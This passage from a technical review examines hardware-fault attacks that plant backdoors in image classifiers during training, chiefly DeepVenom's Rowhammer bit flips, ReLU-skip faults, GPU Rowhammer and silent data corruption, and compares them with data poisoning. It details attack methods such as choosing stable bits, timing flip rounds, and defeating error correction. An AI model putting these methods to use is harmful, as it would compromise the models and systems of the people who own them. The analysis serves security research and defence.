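Fine-tuning changes every weight, but only slightly. A weight that moves from 0.0100 to 0.0101 keeps its exponent, while the lower bits of its fraction change unpredictably. When Cai and colleagues compared weights before and after fine-tuning, each fraction bit had changed about half the time. The highest exponent bit and the three lowest exponent bits seldom changed from 0 to 1.

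Flipping one of the three lowest exponent bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2, 4 or 16, so 0.01 becomes 0.02, 0.04 or 0.16. The highest exponent bit is just as stable, but flipping it ruins training, as in the feature-map attack. Cai and colleagues also excluded the sign bit and the exponent bits that are usually 1, because flipping them changes a small weight too little.

Increasing a weight can strengthen the trigger's effect while hardly affecting ordinary images. For example, suppose the weight multiplies an activation that is 10 when the trigger is present and 0.2 when it is not. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.16 raises its contribution from 0.1 to 1.6 for triggered images, but only from 0.002 to 0.032 for ordinary ones. The two terms of the loss favour such weights.

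### Several local copies and repeated rounds

Two people who fine-tune the same public network with different random last layers end up with slightly different features, and some of their signature neurons may differ. A trigger and a set of flips that suit a single local copy may therefore suit the victim's copy less well. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned five local copies side by side, each with its own random last layer and its own signature neurons. They then minimised the average loss:

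ℓ_δ^e = (1/u) Σ ℓ_δi and ℓ_B^e = (1/u) Σ ℓ_Bi,

where u is the number of copies. They accepted a flip only if the bit had the right starting value in all five copies. They report that this raised the victim's success rate by 12% on average compared with using one copy, but they left out the detailed results for lack of space.

The attacker flips bits in several rounds so that the model doesn't forget the backdoor as fine-tuning continues. The first round comes once the features have settled, which in most tests is halfway through fine-tuning. From then on, the attacker tests the local copies every 100 batches. If the average success rate has dropped below 97%, the attacker updates the trigger and searches for more bits to flip. This produces a schedule of which bits to flip in the victim's copy and when. The attacker adds the trigger patch to images only after the victim has finished training,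 so they use the version from the last round.

In VGG16, the first of seven rounds took 12 flips and the other six took seven in total. The later rounds in most networks needed only one or two flips each, probably because they just had to correct a backdoor that was already in place. When Cai and colleagues carried out only the first round, the backdoor's success rate was high immediately afterwards but fell to 51.5% for VGG16 and 36.5% for ResNet50 by the end of fine-tuning.

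### Flipping the bits in real memory

The attacker first tests the machine's memory for weak cells and records where they are and in which direction they flip. They must then find out where the chosen weights will be in memory. In attacks on finished models, these positions are easy to calculate because each layer's weights start at the beginning of a memory page. Training software doesn't align weights this way, so the attacker works out the starting position from traces that the victim's program leaves in the processor's cache as it loads the weights.

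Next, the attacker gets the operating system to place the pages containing the target weights on memory with a weak cell at exactly the right position. One placement at the start is enough for all the rounds, because no two rounds need the same page. The attacker then tracks training progress through the cache and hammers the neighbouring rows when each round is due. The flips must hit the main copy of the weights, because PyTorch resets its temporary working copies in every iteration.

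Cai and colleagues tested machines with four generations of Intel processors and memory from two major manufacturers, made between 2015 and 2021. All of them were vulnerable to Rowhammer. For the main evaluation, they used one computer with 16 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and another with 8 gigabytes of DDR4. The DDR4 memory had a built-in countermeasure, which they bypassed. More than 99% of the attempted bit flips succeeded.

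That figure covers only the intended flips, and Cai and colleagues don't report how many other bits flipped by accident. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that accidental flips make attacks on finished models unreliable if the attacker chooses the bits first and then looks for matching cells. They cite an estimate that 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. If these were evenly spread, a 4-kilobyte page would contain about 16 of them, so hammering it for one target bit could flip several others. In modules where most pages have only one weak cell, as the feature-map study assumed, accidental flips would be rarer but matching cells would be harder to find.

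Attacking a model during fine-tuning has two advantages over attacking a finished one. Training may repair small accidental changes, and the attacker can spread the flips over many iterations. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, consider it highly difficult to flip several chosen bits at the same time. *DeepVenom* flips them one after another, but it still needs a matching weak memory cell for every bit on its schedule.

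### Results and the trigger-only control

Cai and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset, including traffic signs (GTSRB), satellite images (EuroSat) and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). For each combination, they computed one schedule and applied it to ten fine-tuning runs. As a control, they used the same trigger on models without flips.

| Network and dataset | Bit flips (rounds) | Success, trigger alone | Success, trigger and flips | Difference (points) | Clean accuracy, before and after flips |
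|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 19 (7) | 18.0% | 98.8% | 80.8 | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 15 (12) | 46.6% | 97.8% | 51.2 | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 11 (3) | 53.5% | 95.8% | 42.3 | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| ResNet50, EuroSat | 49 (17) | 58.6% | 99.8% | 41.2 | 98.4%, 98.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 47 (10) | 1.5% | 97.0% | 95.5 | 85.8%, 85.5% |

The average success rate was 97.8%, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points in every case. On the victims' models, nearly all the scheduled flips took effect, compared with little more than half for the two older attacks. This suggests that restricting the search to stable bits solved the problem of predicting bit values.

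The success rates varied little between the ten runs of each combination, with standard deviations of at most 4.4 points, which shows that a given schedule works on many victims. Each combination had only one schedule, so the runs don't show how much the results would vary between schedules. Cai and colleagues also always targeted the second class in each dataset, and other classes might be easier or harder to target.

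The difference between the two success rates measures how much the flips added for a particular trigger. Their effect is clearest for the vision transformer (ViT), where the trigger covered only 0.51% of the image. Without flips, this trigger worked on 1.5% of images, barely above the 1% expected by chance with 100 equally common classes. The flips therefore account for almost the entire backdoor in this network.

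In the other networks, the trigger covered 9.76% of the image, about ten times the area used in the feature-map study. A patch this large can fool a benign model by itself, and it did so 58.6% of the time with ResNet50. The bit flips raised that rate to 99.8%. The gain of 41 points is large, but quoting only the final rate would overstate the effect of the flips.

Even the difference may overstate what an attacker gains by flipping bits. Cai and colleagues developed each trigger together with the flips and then tested it without them. An attacker who couldn't flip bits would instead optimise a patch to fool the local copies directly, and that patch might succeed more than 58.6% of the time. The feature-map study included a test of this kind, but *DeepVenom* did not. The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of planting the backdoor, since an adversarial patch requires neither access to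 the victim's machine nor vulnerable memory.

*DeepVenom* requires much less of the attacker after training than *DeepBaR* does. One patch works on nearly any image, and the attacker never needs the victim's weights, whereas *DeepBaR* requires them for every fooling image. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues count the local copies and the complicated Rowhammer procedure among *DeepVenom*'s disadvantages.

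### Changes in learning rate and optimiser

The attacker doesn't know the victim's training settings, so Cai and colleagues tested the same schedules on victims who used different learning rates or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of the Adam optimiser. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Network and dataset | Adam, 0.00001 | Adam, 0.00002 (default) | Adam, 0.00005 | SGD, 0.0005 | SGD, 0.001 |
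|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 97.7% | 95.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 58.0% |
| ResNet50, EuroSat | 99.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 72.9% | 98.3% | 82.2% |

The worst result, 58.0% for ResNet18 on SVHN, is hardly better than the 53.5% that the trigger achieved alone under the default settings. Cai and colleagues didn't repeat the control for each setting, so the comparison is only approximate, but the flips may have contributed almost nothing to this result. They point out that this schedule had only three rounds, which left a long time for the backdoor to fade.

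They also blame the mismatch between the attacker's and the victim's settings. But the attacker's local copies used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005, so the settings matched only in the middle column. With Adam, every network did worse at that rate than at the two lower ones. The victim's step size seems to matter more than whether the attacker guessed it correctly.

A rough calculation, which is not in *DeepVenom*, suggests why. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in each step, or by less if successive gradients point in different directions. At the default rate of 0.00002, undoing a flip from 0.01 to 0.16 would take about 7,500 steps in the same direction, but fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has only about 3,900 steps left after the halfway point. At 0.00005, it would take about 3,000 steps. Training can also weaken the backdoor by changing other weights, which is probably why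 it can fade much sooner, and larger steps speed up these changes too.

### Timing and further training

The attack can still succeed if the attacker doesn't know how far training has progressed. Cai and colleagues also tried starting the attack at different points and running its rounds at fixed intervals of about 100 iterations instead of on the original schedule. Starting anywhere in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the success rate by less than 2% for VGG16 on traffic signs and by less than 1% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 on SVHN was more sensitive, with a success rate of 84.7% when the attack began at the start of fine-tuning.

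Starting too late is riskier because training may end before the attacker has finished. When the attack began at the end of fine-tuning, its success rate fell to 87.2% for ResNet50 and 88.2% for ResNet18 on SVHN. The late start affected the vision transformer most. The first round reached the limit of 20 flips with a success rate of only about 70% on the local copies, so the attack needed a second round of 18 more flips.

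Li and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, which they didn't test, of flipping a single bit in the last stage of training so that the victim saves the backdoor with the finished model. Their own attack flips a bit in the last layer of a finished model and requires the exact weights, which the attacker in *DeepVenom* doesn't have.

To see whether the backdoor would fade, Cai and colleagues trained two of the infected models on clean data for half as long again, which was ten more epochs for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and one more for the vision transformer. The backdoor's success rate fell by only 1.3%. They did not include VGG16 or ResNet50, the networks in which the backdoor had faded most after a single round.

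The timing test partly fills this gap for VGG16. When the attack began at the start of fine-tuning, all seven rounds ended after about 600 iterations, and the backdoor barely weakened over the remaining thousands of iterations. So the repeated rounds seem to make the backdoor last, not just renew it shortly before training ends.

Cai and colleagues don't specify which of these runs used physical Rowhammer and which changed the bits in software. The distinction matters little for questions about learning and forgetting, since a flipped bit affects training the same way in both cases. It would matter for questions about accidental flips, which don't occur when the bits are changed in software.

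### How much the attacker must know

The attacker needs data from the victim's task to find the signature neurons and to compute the trigger and the flips. Cai and colleagues repeated the whole attack with smaller shares of the victim's dataset:

| Share of the data | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| 4% | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 3% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| 2% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
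| 1% | 47.8% | 40.2% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10, the attacker has about 50 images per class, and the success rate of 47.8% is close to what the trigger from the main experiment achieved without flips. With 1% of CIFAR-100, the attacker has only about five images per class, too few for a reliable average. The standard deviation for the vision transformer was 37 points at this level, so the attack worked well on some victims and failed on others. The number of images probably matters more than the percentage, so 5% of a much smaller dataset might not be enough.

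A second attack by the same research group removes this requirement. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *WBP*, assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's task at all. The attacker chooses the bits once, using only the public network and 256 images from the data on which its developers trained it. Instead of imitating a target class, the flips push the features of triggered images as far as possible from those of ordinary images. The measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

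MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are the features of two ordinary images, y and y′ those of two triggered images, and k is a function that is high when its two inputs are similar. The distance is large if triggered images resemble one another but not ordinary images.

Across 24 combinations of networks and tasks, this attack succeeded on 99.3% of images on average, with a mean of 26 flips and as few as 11. However, the attacker does not control which wrong class the trigger produces. Any wrong class counts as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular class. In models fine-tuned on traffic signs, the trigger caused VGG16 to assign images to class 38 and ResNet18 to assign them to class 16.

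The *WBP* backdoor also lasted through much longer training. When the victims trained four networks, including VGG16, for ten times as long as usual, the average success rate was still 97.5%.

### From CPUs to GPUs

All the physical attacks in *DeepVenom* targeted fine-tuning on a CPU, where the weights are in the computer's main memory. Most people train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which often have their own memory. Cai and colleagues also tested two of their schedules on models fine-tuned on an NVIDIA A40 GPU, but they emulated the bit flips in software. The success rates differed from those on the CPU by less than 1.4%, which shows that flipping the chosen bits has the same effect when a GPU does the calculations. The test did not establish whether an attacker could flip those bits in the GPU's memory.

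The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy were concerned that the attack was restricted to CPUs. They also questioned how easily an attacker could get onto the victim's machine, obtain part of the dataset and follow the training. Cai and colleagues argued that the attack would extend to GPUs that share main memory with the CPU. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, have since planted backdoors through such shared memory, and *GPUHammer* (2025) describes real bit flips in a GPU's separate memory. Both attacks, however, targeted models that had already been trained.

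## Whether the required faults can be produced on training hardware

*FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* simulate a fault that forces ReLUs to output zero while a network is being trained. Researchers have forced a ReLU to output zero on a real chip, but nobody appears to have done so on a chip that was training a network. In *DeepVenom*, Cai and colleagues flipped chosen bits in real memory during fine-tuning.

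### Lasers, glitches and pulses

The ReLU-skip fault comes from an experiment on an Arduino, a hobbyist circuit board. In *DeepLaser*, Breier and colleagues opened the package of the board's ATmega328P microcontroller so that a near-infrared laser could reach the back of the silicon. The laser disturbed the program only within a region of about 50 × 70 micrometres, or 0.04% of the 3 × 3 mm chip. The timing also had to be exact. Each instruction takes 62.5 nanoseconds, and some activation functions ran for more than 2,000 instructions, so the researchers varied the delay of the laser pulse until they had targeted every instruction.

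The experimenters also had a timing signal that a real attacker would lack. Their program raised the voltage on one of the board's pins when the activation function began, which started the laser's countdown. An attacker would have to work out the right moment from outside, perhaps from the chip's power consumption. The experiment faulted one activation function at a time, whereas the attack in *FooBaR* needs about 25 skips in a single forward pass. The chip also could not have trained that network, because it has 2 kilobytes of working memory and the network's 111,000 parameters would take up about 440 kilobytes.

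Attackers can also make a chip skip instructions without a laser, using brief glitches in the supply voltage or clock signal. In *FooBaR*, Breier and colleagues cite equipment for this that costs less than $100, and Dumont and colleagues describe glitching as the low-cost option. The attacker still needs access to the board's power or clock lines. A glitch affects the whole chip instead of one small spot, so the attacker can choose which instruction to skip only by timing the glitch.

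An electromagnetic pulse can cause a fault through the chip's package, without wires. *The Weight of a Bit*, by Breier and colleagues, describes earlier work in which Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and lasers to skip single instructions on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The chip was running a small image network that was already trained, and skipping one instruction could change the network's prediction.

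*The Weight of a Bit* shows how imprecise a pulse can be. Breier and colleagues mounted a pulse generator on a converted 3D printer and held its 4 mm probe one millimetre above a 4-megabyte memory chip. A single 300-volt pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million. Around 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became invalid numbers, and the models' accuracy collapsed. The same locations failed again over several days of testing, which would help an attacker, but the pulse overwrote whole rows of data at once. The researchers chose a large probe to hit several memory banks together, so a smaller one might do less damage. They then ran the damaged models on a separate GPU, so the pulse never disturbed a calculation.

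### Undervolting from software

All these methods require physical access, and *FooBaR* is inconsistent about whether the attacker has it. Breier and colleagues assume in one passage that the attacker can physically reach the training device, but in another they expect the attacker to induce faults remotely, because training usually takes place on servers with limited access.

Besides Rowhammer, they suggest undervolting, as in the attacks Plundervolt and V0ltpwn. Many processors let software lower their supply voltage to save power, but if it drops too far, some instructions give wrong results. Both attacks targeted Intel processors and required administrator rights, because they aimed to break into protected areas that even an administrator should not be able to tamper with. They corrupted the results of multiplications and similar operations, which is different from skipping the jump in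 a ReLU.

An attacker with administrator rights on a training machine has easier options than undervolting. They could add a few lines to the training program that set the outputs of the chosen ReLUs to zero. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software could plant the same backdoor. Undervolting would leave the program unchanged, but it would give the attacker much less control over the resulting faults.

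Breier and colleagues also mention remote voltage glitches on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. These glitches could matter to people who train networks on FPGAs, but the simulations in *FooBaR* don't model one.

### How many faults the attacks need

The 25-neuron attack in *FooBaR* takes about 73,000 skips per epoch, given about 5,850 training images of the digit 8. To silence a late convolutional layer of VGG-19 with 14 × 14 × 512 outputs, the attack in *DeepBaR* must zero about 117 million outputs per epoch. These are rough estimates that appear in neither paper.

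| Attack | Faulted images per epoch | Outputs zeroed per image | Outputs zeroed per epoch | Skips per epoch if each zeroes up to 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FooBaR*, 25 neurons | 2,925 | 25 | 73,000 | 2,925 |
| *FooBaR*, whole layer | 2,925 | 128 | 374,000 | 11,700 |
| *DeepBaR*, late VGG-19 layer | 1,170 | 100,352 | 117 million | 3.7 million |

At one perfectly aimed skip per second, 73,000 skips would take 20 hours and 117 million would take almost four years. Some of the skips would be unnecessary, because a ReLU with a negative input outputs zero anyway, but the attacker can't easily tell which. *DeepVenom* needed only 11 to 49 bit flips for an entire fine-tuning run.

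### Skipping instructions in vectorised code

The Arduino program computed one neuron at a time, so one skip zeroed one output. Training hardware processes many numbers at once. *GPUHammer* explains that an Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and that all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. If a fault made a whole warp skip an instruction, it could affect 32 outputs. The last column of the table assumes that these outputs all belong to the same image, in which case one skip per image would be enough for the 25 neurons in *FooBaR*.

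On training hardware, skipping an instruction might not produce the zeros that the attacker wants. Software for GPUs and for the vector units of CPUs usually computes ReLU with a single instruction that compares each number with zero and keeps the larger one. This code doesn't have the jump that the laser skipped in *DeepLaser*. If the processor skips the comparison, negative numbers may pass through unchanged. If it skips the instruction that stores the result, the old contents of the memory remain, which are zeros only if the program cleared that memory beforehand.

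A different fault might still silence many neurons at once, for example by corrupting a number that scales an entire layer. No published experiment appears to have done this on a GPU during training. The vectorised estimates therefore show how much work an attacker could save if a suitable instruction exists, but nobody has yet identified one.

### Picking one class out of a mixed batch

The attacker must inject faults only while the device is processing images of one class. This is easiest on a device that processes one image at a time. If the device learns from its own camera, the attacker could hold an object of that class in front of it and would know when to inject the fault.

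Training in batches makes it much harder to aim faults at images of the target class. With 1,000 equally common classes and 64 images per batch, an image of the target class appears in only about one batch in 16. The attacker must know which batch contains it and where in the batch it is, and training programs normally reshuffle the images every epoch. An attacker who could read the dataset and knew the random seed for the shuffling could predict the order. That would take detailed knowledge of the victim's setup, though not permission to change the data.

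The attacker also has very little time to inject a fault. For a batch of 64 images, the late VGG-19 layer produces about 6.4 million outputs. A workstation GPU that moves 768 gigabytes per second can read and write them in roughly 70 microseconds, or about one microsecond per image. Its cores also process several images at once, so a disturbance to the whole chip would affect images of other classes too, however well the attacker timed it.

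### Small devices and data centres

Physical attacks are most plausible on devices that an attacker can buy, borrow or find in a public place, but such devices rarely train networks. The usual software for microcontrollers compresses a trained model and installs it, as Breier and colleagues describe in *The Weight of a Bit*. By the time the model is on a chip that the attacker can easily reach, it has already been trained somewhere else.

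A device that fine-tunes a small model on its owner's data would be a better target, because it might process one image at a time with simple code and the attack might need only thousands of faults. None of the physical experiments described above tested this case, even though it is the most realistic setting for the ReLU-skip fault.

In a data centre, the attacker would need to be an insider or to have tampered with the hardware before delivery. Large training runs also spread the work over many processors. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). An attacker who could disturb only one of them would probably reach too few of the target examples to plant a backdoor by this method.

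### Rowhammer on shared memory

Rowhammer does not require physical access, but it works only where the memory has weak cells. Roy and colleagues, who tested three DDR4 chips, explain that even chips of the same type from one manufacturer have very different patterns of weak cells, so the attacker must map the memory of the victim's own machine before the attack. The pattern becomes predictable after about 200 to 500 refresh cycles of sustained hammering. Roy and colleagues achieved success rates close to 90% on all three chips, with clean accuracy above 83%, by choosing which parts of the model to place on which weak pages.

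The method relies on knowing the exact weights of a finished model. To use it during training, an attacker would have to combine it with something like *DeepVenom*'s search for bits that stay the same.

*BridgeHammer* extended this kind of attack to a graphics processor built into the same chip as the CPU. Wang and colleagues used an Intel Core i7-8700, where both processors share the main memory. Their program paused the victim's program twice, first to move the chosen weights onto weak memory and then to flip the bits. Across six combinations of network and number format, the backdoor worked on an average of 88.9% of triggered images.

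The pauses are a demanding assumption, since Linux normally lets an ordinary program pause another only if the same user runs both. The method for moving the weights also relies on a model file that the attacker can read. The operating system can drop weights from memory and reload them because the file still contains the same values. During training, the weights no longer match the original file, so this step would not work without changes.

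### Rowhammer on graphics cards

In 2025, *GPUHammer* demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a graphics card with its own memory, an Nvidia RTX A6000. It found eight flips in four memory banks, and a single flip could lower a model's accuracy by up to 80%. It found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

The number of flips then rose quickly. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 graphics cards and found that nearly all the RTX A6000 cards were vulnerable. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, discovered how to hammer the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in protection. Their comparison for the RTX A6000 also includes *GPUBreach* (2026):

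| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 |
| Hu and colleagues | 758 |
| Lin and colleagues | 114,488 |

Even at the highest rate, an attacker could not choose freely which bits to flip. Nvidia's cards use 2-megabyte memory pages by default, each with about 16.8 million bit positions. At the rate in the last row, a 48-gigabyte card would contain about 5.5 million weak cells, or one for every three positions. If the cells were evenly spread, most positions would have no weak cell in any page on the card. This rough calculation, which does not appear in any of the papers, suggests that an attacker would have to choose weights to suit the available cells instead of following a fixed schedule like *DeepVenom*'s.

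Error-correcting memory makes the attack even harder, because it stores extra bits with the data that let it repair some errors and detect others. Lin and colleagues concluded that on the RTX A6000 it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, and the card then changes a correct bit and continues with four wrong bits. With error correction turned on, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error.

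Hammering causes an average of about one detected error per hour, and each one stops every program on the card and forces a reset. A victim would probably notice a training run that kept crashing. The attacker can search for suitable triple flips without triggering these crashes, but the search took about four days, and a backdoor like *DeepVenom*'s needs at least 11 chosen flips. Error correction doesn't stop Rowhammer completely, but it makes a precise and unnoticed change to the weights much less likely.

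Error-correcting code (ECC) is off by default on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, according to Hu and colleagues. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four card models from a cloud provider that had ECC turned off and gave customers no way to turn it on.

The cards that run the largest training jobs use a different type of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the one HBM card they tested, an A30, or on the newer GDDR6 cards. This doesn't prove that HBM is immune, because their method relied on details of how the older cards protect their memory. *GPUHammer* notes that other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after around 20,000 accesses, in laboratory tests with special equipment. But nobody appears to have planted a backdoor through HBM during training.

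The attacker must also run a program on the victim's card, which is possible when a cloud service shares one card among several customers. An outsider would not have this opportunity if the victim rented whole cards and let nobody else use them.

An attacker who does share a card may not need to target the weights. *GPUBreach* and the attack by Hu and colleagues flip bits in the card's page tables, which control which memory each program can use. The attacker can then take over other programs' memory, and Hu and colleagues also gained access to all of the computer's main memory. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues took over memory this way in about a minute. Someone with that much control could rewrite the training program or the weights directly, so the hardware fault would be only the first step of a more conventional attack.

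Ruining a model is also much easier than planting a backdoor. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) targeted the few values that compressed models store at high precision, where almost any flip does damage. Without needing to know the weights, they flipped up to four bits per epoch while a victim fine-tuned six networks for 50 epochs. Four of the networks dropped to random-guess accuracy in every run, and the other two dropped from over 94% to 16.4% and 24.6%. The owner would notice this damage at once.

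### Faults that go unnoticed in large training runs

Hardware also fails without an attacker. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor gives a wrong result without signaling an error. Xia and colleagues report that the team behind Google's Gemini language models estimated that such events could affect its training every one to two weeks. In Meta's training of Llama 3, silent data corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected interruptions involving GPUs, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. That figure excludes errors the operators never noticed.

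Error-correcting memory doesn't catch all of these faults, because many arise in the circuits that do the calculations. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists heat and heavy workloads among the conditions that make these faults more likely. Worn or defective hardware can also make small errors repeatedly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes evidence from real training runs that such defects can alter gradients and parameters without causing a failure.

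*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied how hardware errors affect training, using machines that a company's routine checks had found faulty. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and compared their calculations during training. The training loss could look normal despite the errors, though in extreme cases it rose sharply and the model was ruined. An operator who watches only the loss could therefore miss faults that an attacker had caused.

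The backdoors in *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* depend on faults that repeatedly hit the same class, so random faults don't plant them. A defective chip corrupts whatever data it receives, and shuffling spreads the classes across the batches. The chip's errors may reduce the model's accuracy, but nobody has computed an input to exploit them.

The attack also involves far more faults. Operators describe silent corruption every week or two, whereas the attack on VGG-19 zeroes more than 100 million outputs per epoch. Experience with rare faults doesn't show that so many deliberate ones would go unnoticed.

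None of the papers on these attacks reports anyone using hardware faults to plant a backdoor in a real training run. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* stated in July 2025 that attackers were not actively using Rowhammer against GPUs. An August 2026 security notice from OSG, which connects computing clusters for scientific research, warned its members about *GPUThor* but described only the researchers' own demonstrations.

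## Differences from backdoors planted by poisoned data or by later faults

The four training-time attacks put the backdoor in the finished model file without altering the dataset. Data poisoning also puts the backdoor in the file, but it leaves altered examples in the dataset. Bit flips in a finished model change neither the dataset nor the file. In the table, the stop-sign detector by Gu and colleagues represents classic data poisoning.

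| Attack | What changes, and when | What the attacker must see or know | What it takes to use the backdoor | Could a data audit reveal it? | Does it survive reloading? | Does it survive further clean training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Images and labels, before training | The task, with write access to some of the data | A fixed trigger | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *FooBaR* | ReLU outputs, during training | The class of each image as the chip processes it | Weights and biases of the faulted neurons, and a new input each time | No | Yes | Untested; its authors expect not |
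| *DeepBaR* | ReLU outputs, during fine-tuning | The class of each image as the chip processes it | The model's weights and code, and a new input each time | No | Yes | Untested |
| Feature-map attack | Bits in stored feature maps, during fine-tuning | The class of each image, and part of the architecture | About 2,900 queries to find a trigger, which then stays fixed | No | Yes | Untested |
| *DeepVenom* | Bits in weights, during fine-tuning | The public model, the task, about 5% of the data and rough progress | A fixed trigger | No | Yes | Yes, in two networks |
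| Bit flips in a finished model | Bits in weights, after training | Usually the exact weights, and some test data | A fixed trigger | No | No | No, if training starts from the stored file |

Reloading a saved model removes a backdoor only if it was planted after the owner saved the model. Faults during training alter the weights before then, so every later copy contains the backdoor.

Breier and colleagues expect further training to make *FooBaR*'s old fooling inputs useless, but an attacker who could recover the new weights might compute new inputs. These would work if the retrained network still linked a silent layer to the target class, which nobody has tested.

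A data poisoner can upload altered images to a public dataset without access to the victim's computer. An attacker who uses faults does not need to be able to change the data, but has to reach the hardware during training. Breier and colleagues motivate their attack by writing that data poisoning requires full control of the training process, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it, more accurately, as altering a small fraction of the training data.

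### When a fault is equivalent to a poisoned image

The ReLU-skip attacks are closer to data poisoning than they appear in the table. When the attacker zeroes a layer's whole output, the later layers learn exactly what they would learn from an unusual image that has the same label and makes the layer output all zeros without a fault. The derivation below is not in any of the papers.

Split the network at the faulted layer. Let h = g(x; θ₁) be the layer's outputs for an image x, where θ₁ holds all the weights and biases up to that point. Let f(h; θ₂) be the prediction that the later layers compute from h. For an image of the target class c, the gradient for the later parameters is

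∂L(f(h; θ₂), c) / ∂θ₂,

which depends on the image only through h. The fault replaces h with 0. Now suppose the dataset contained a different image, x°, with the label c and with g(x°; θ₁) = 0. The later layers would receive the same zeros and the same label, so they would get the same gradient and make the same update.

With x°, every ReLU in the layer has a sum of zero or less, so its slope is zero and no gradient passes back through it to the earlier layers. The faulted image has the same effect on those layers only if the faulted outputs also pass no gradient back, which depends on how the training program computes the slope.

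Suppose a layer has one neuron, with a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1. Its output feeds the target class with a weight of 0.6 and one other class with a weight of −0.2, and both classes have biases of zero. An image with a single pixel of value 1 gives an output of 0.7, which the fault changes to 0. Both classes then get a probability of 50%, and the update raises the target's bias and lowers the other class's bias by the same amount. A black pixel with the target's label produces the same update without a fault, because its sum is −0.1 and its output is therefore 0.

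If the program calculates the slope from the stored output, the two cases are identical. If it uses the stored input of 0.7, the error that reaches the neuron is 0.6 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the faulted image raises the neuron's weight from 0.8 to 0.84, while the black pixel leaves it at 0.8. This difference doesn't affect the later layers in the same step. Over many steps, however, the earlier layers would become different in the two cases, and the later layers would receive different values from ordinary images.

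The derivation also ignores the effect of batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale a layer's values by their mean and spread across the whole batch. If this happens just before the faulted ReLU, a faulted owl image still contributes its normal values to these statistics, whereas a black image would contribute different values and so change the updates from all the other images in the batch. The equivalence is therefore only approximate for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which both use batch normalisation. It also fails if a shortcut carries information around the faulted layer, as happens at some of the ReLUs in ResNet-50.

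During training, a poisoner would need an image x° that silences the layer under the current weights, which keep changing. An attacker who uses faults avoids this problem. One image might work throughout training if the victim kept the early layers of a public model fixed, but otherwise the poisoner would have to guess. In some networks no image silences the layer at all. In those networks, the attacker who used faults would also be unable to find an exact fooling input after training, because such an input has to silence the layer.

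For the digit 8, the attack in *FooBaR* corresponds to a dataset in which black or noisy pictures, still labelled 8, replace about 2,900 of the 8s. These pictures would make up about 5% of the 60,000 images, and anyone who looked through the 8s would notice them. In *DeepBaR*, the faults hit about 1,170 of some 1.3 million training images, or 0.09%. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write in *(A)iSpy* that conventional backdoor poisoning needs 5% to 10% of the data, and that real attackers can usually control less than 0.1% of an open data source.

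The advantage of the fault attack is that it leaves no trace in the dataset. An auditor would find only ordinary 8s with correct labels. But the attacker has to follow the images in real time and produce thousands or millions of well-aimed faults, whereas a poisoner only has to get the poisoned images into the dataset.

The other attacks correspond less closely to data poisoning. If the attacker faults only some neurons, an equivalent poisoned image would have to silence those neurons and make the rest respond as they would to a normal 8, and such an image may not exist. For the feature-map attack, the image would have to reproduce one altered value in each channel without changing the neighbouring values, which depend on many of the same pixels. *DeepVenom* has no equivalent poisoned image, because its bit flips change the weights directly.

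### Backdoor or easier adversarial example?

Breier and colleagues use the term "fooling backdoor" for what their faults plant in the network, which lets the attacker turn an arbitrary picture into an input for the target class. They acknowledge that this involves no trigger in the traditional sense. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues describe their altered photographs both as adversarial samples and as images with an almost invisible trigger.

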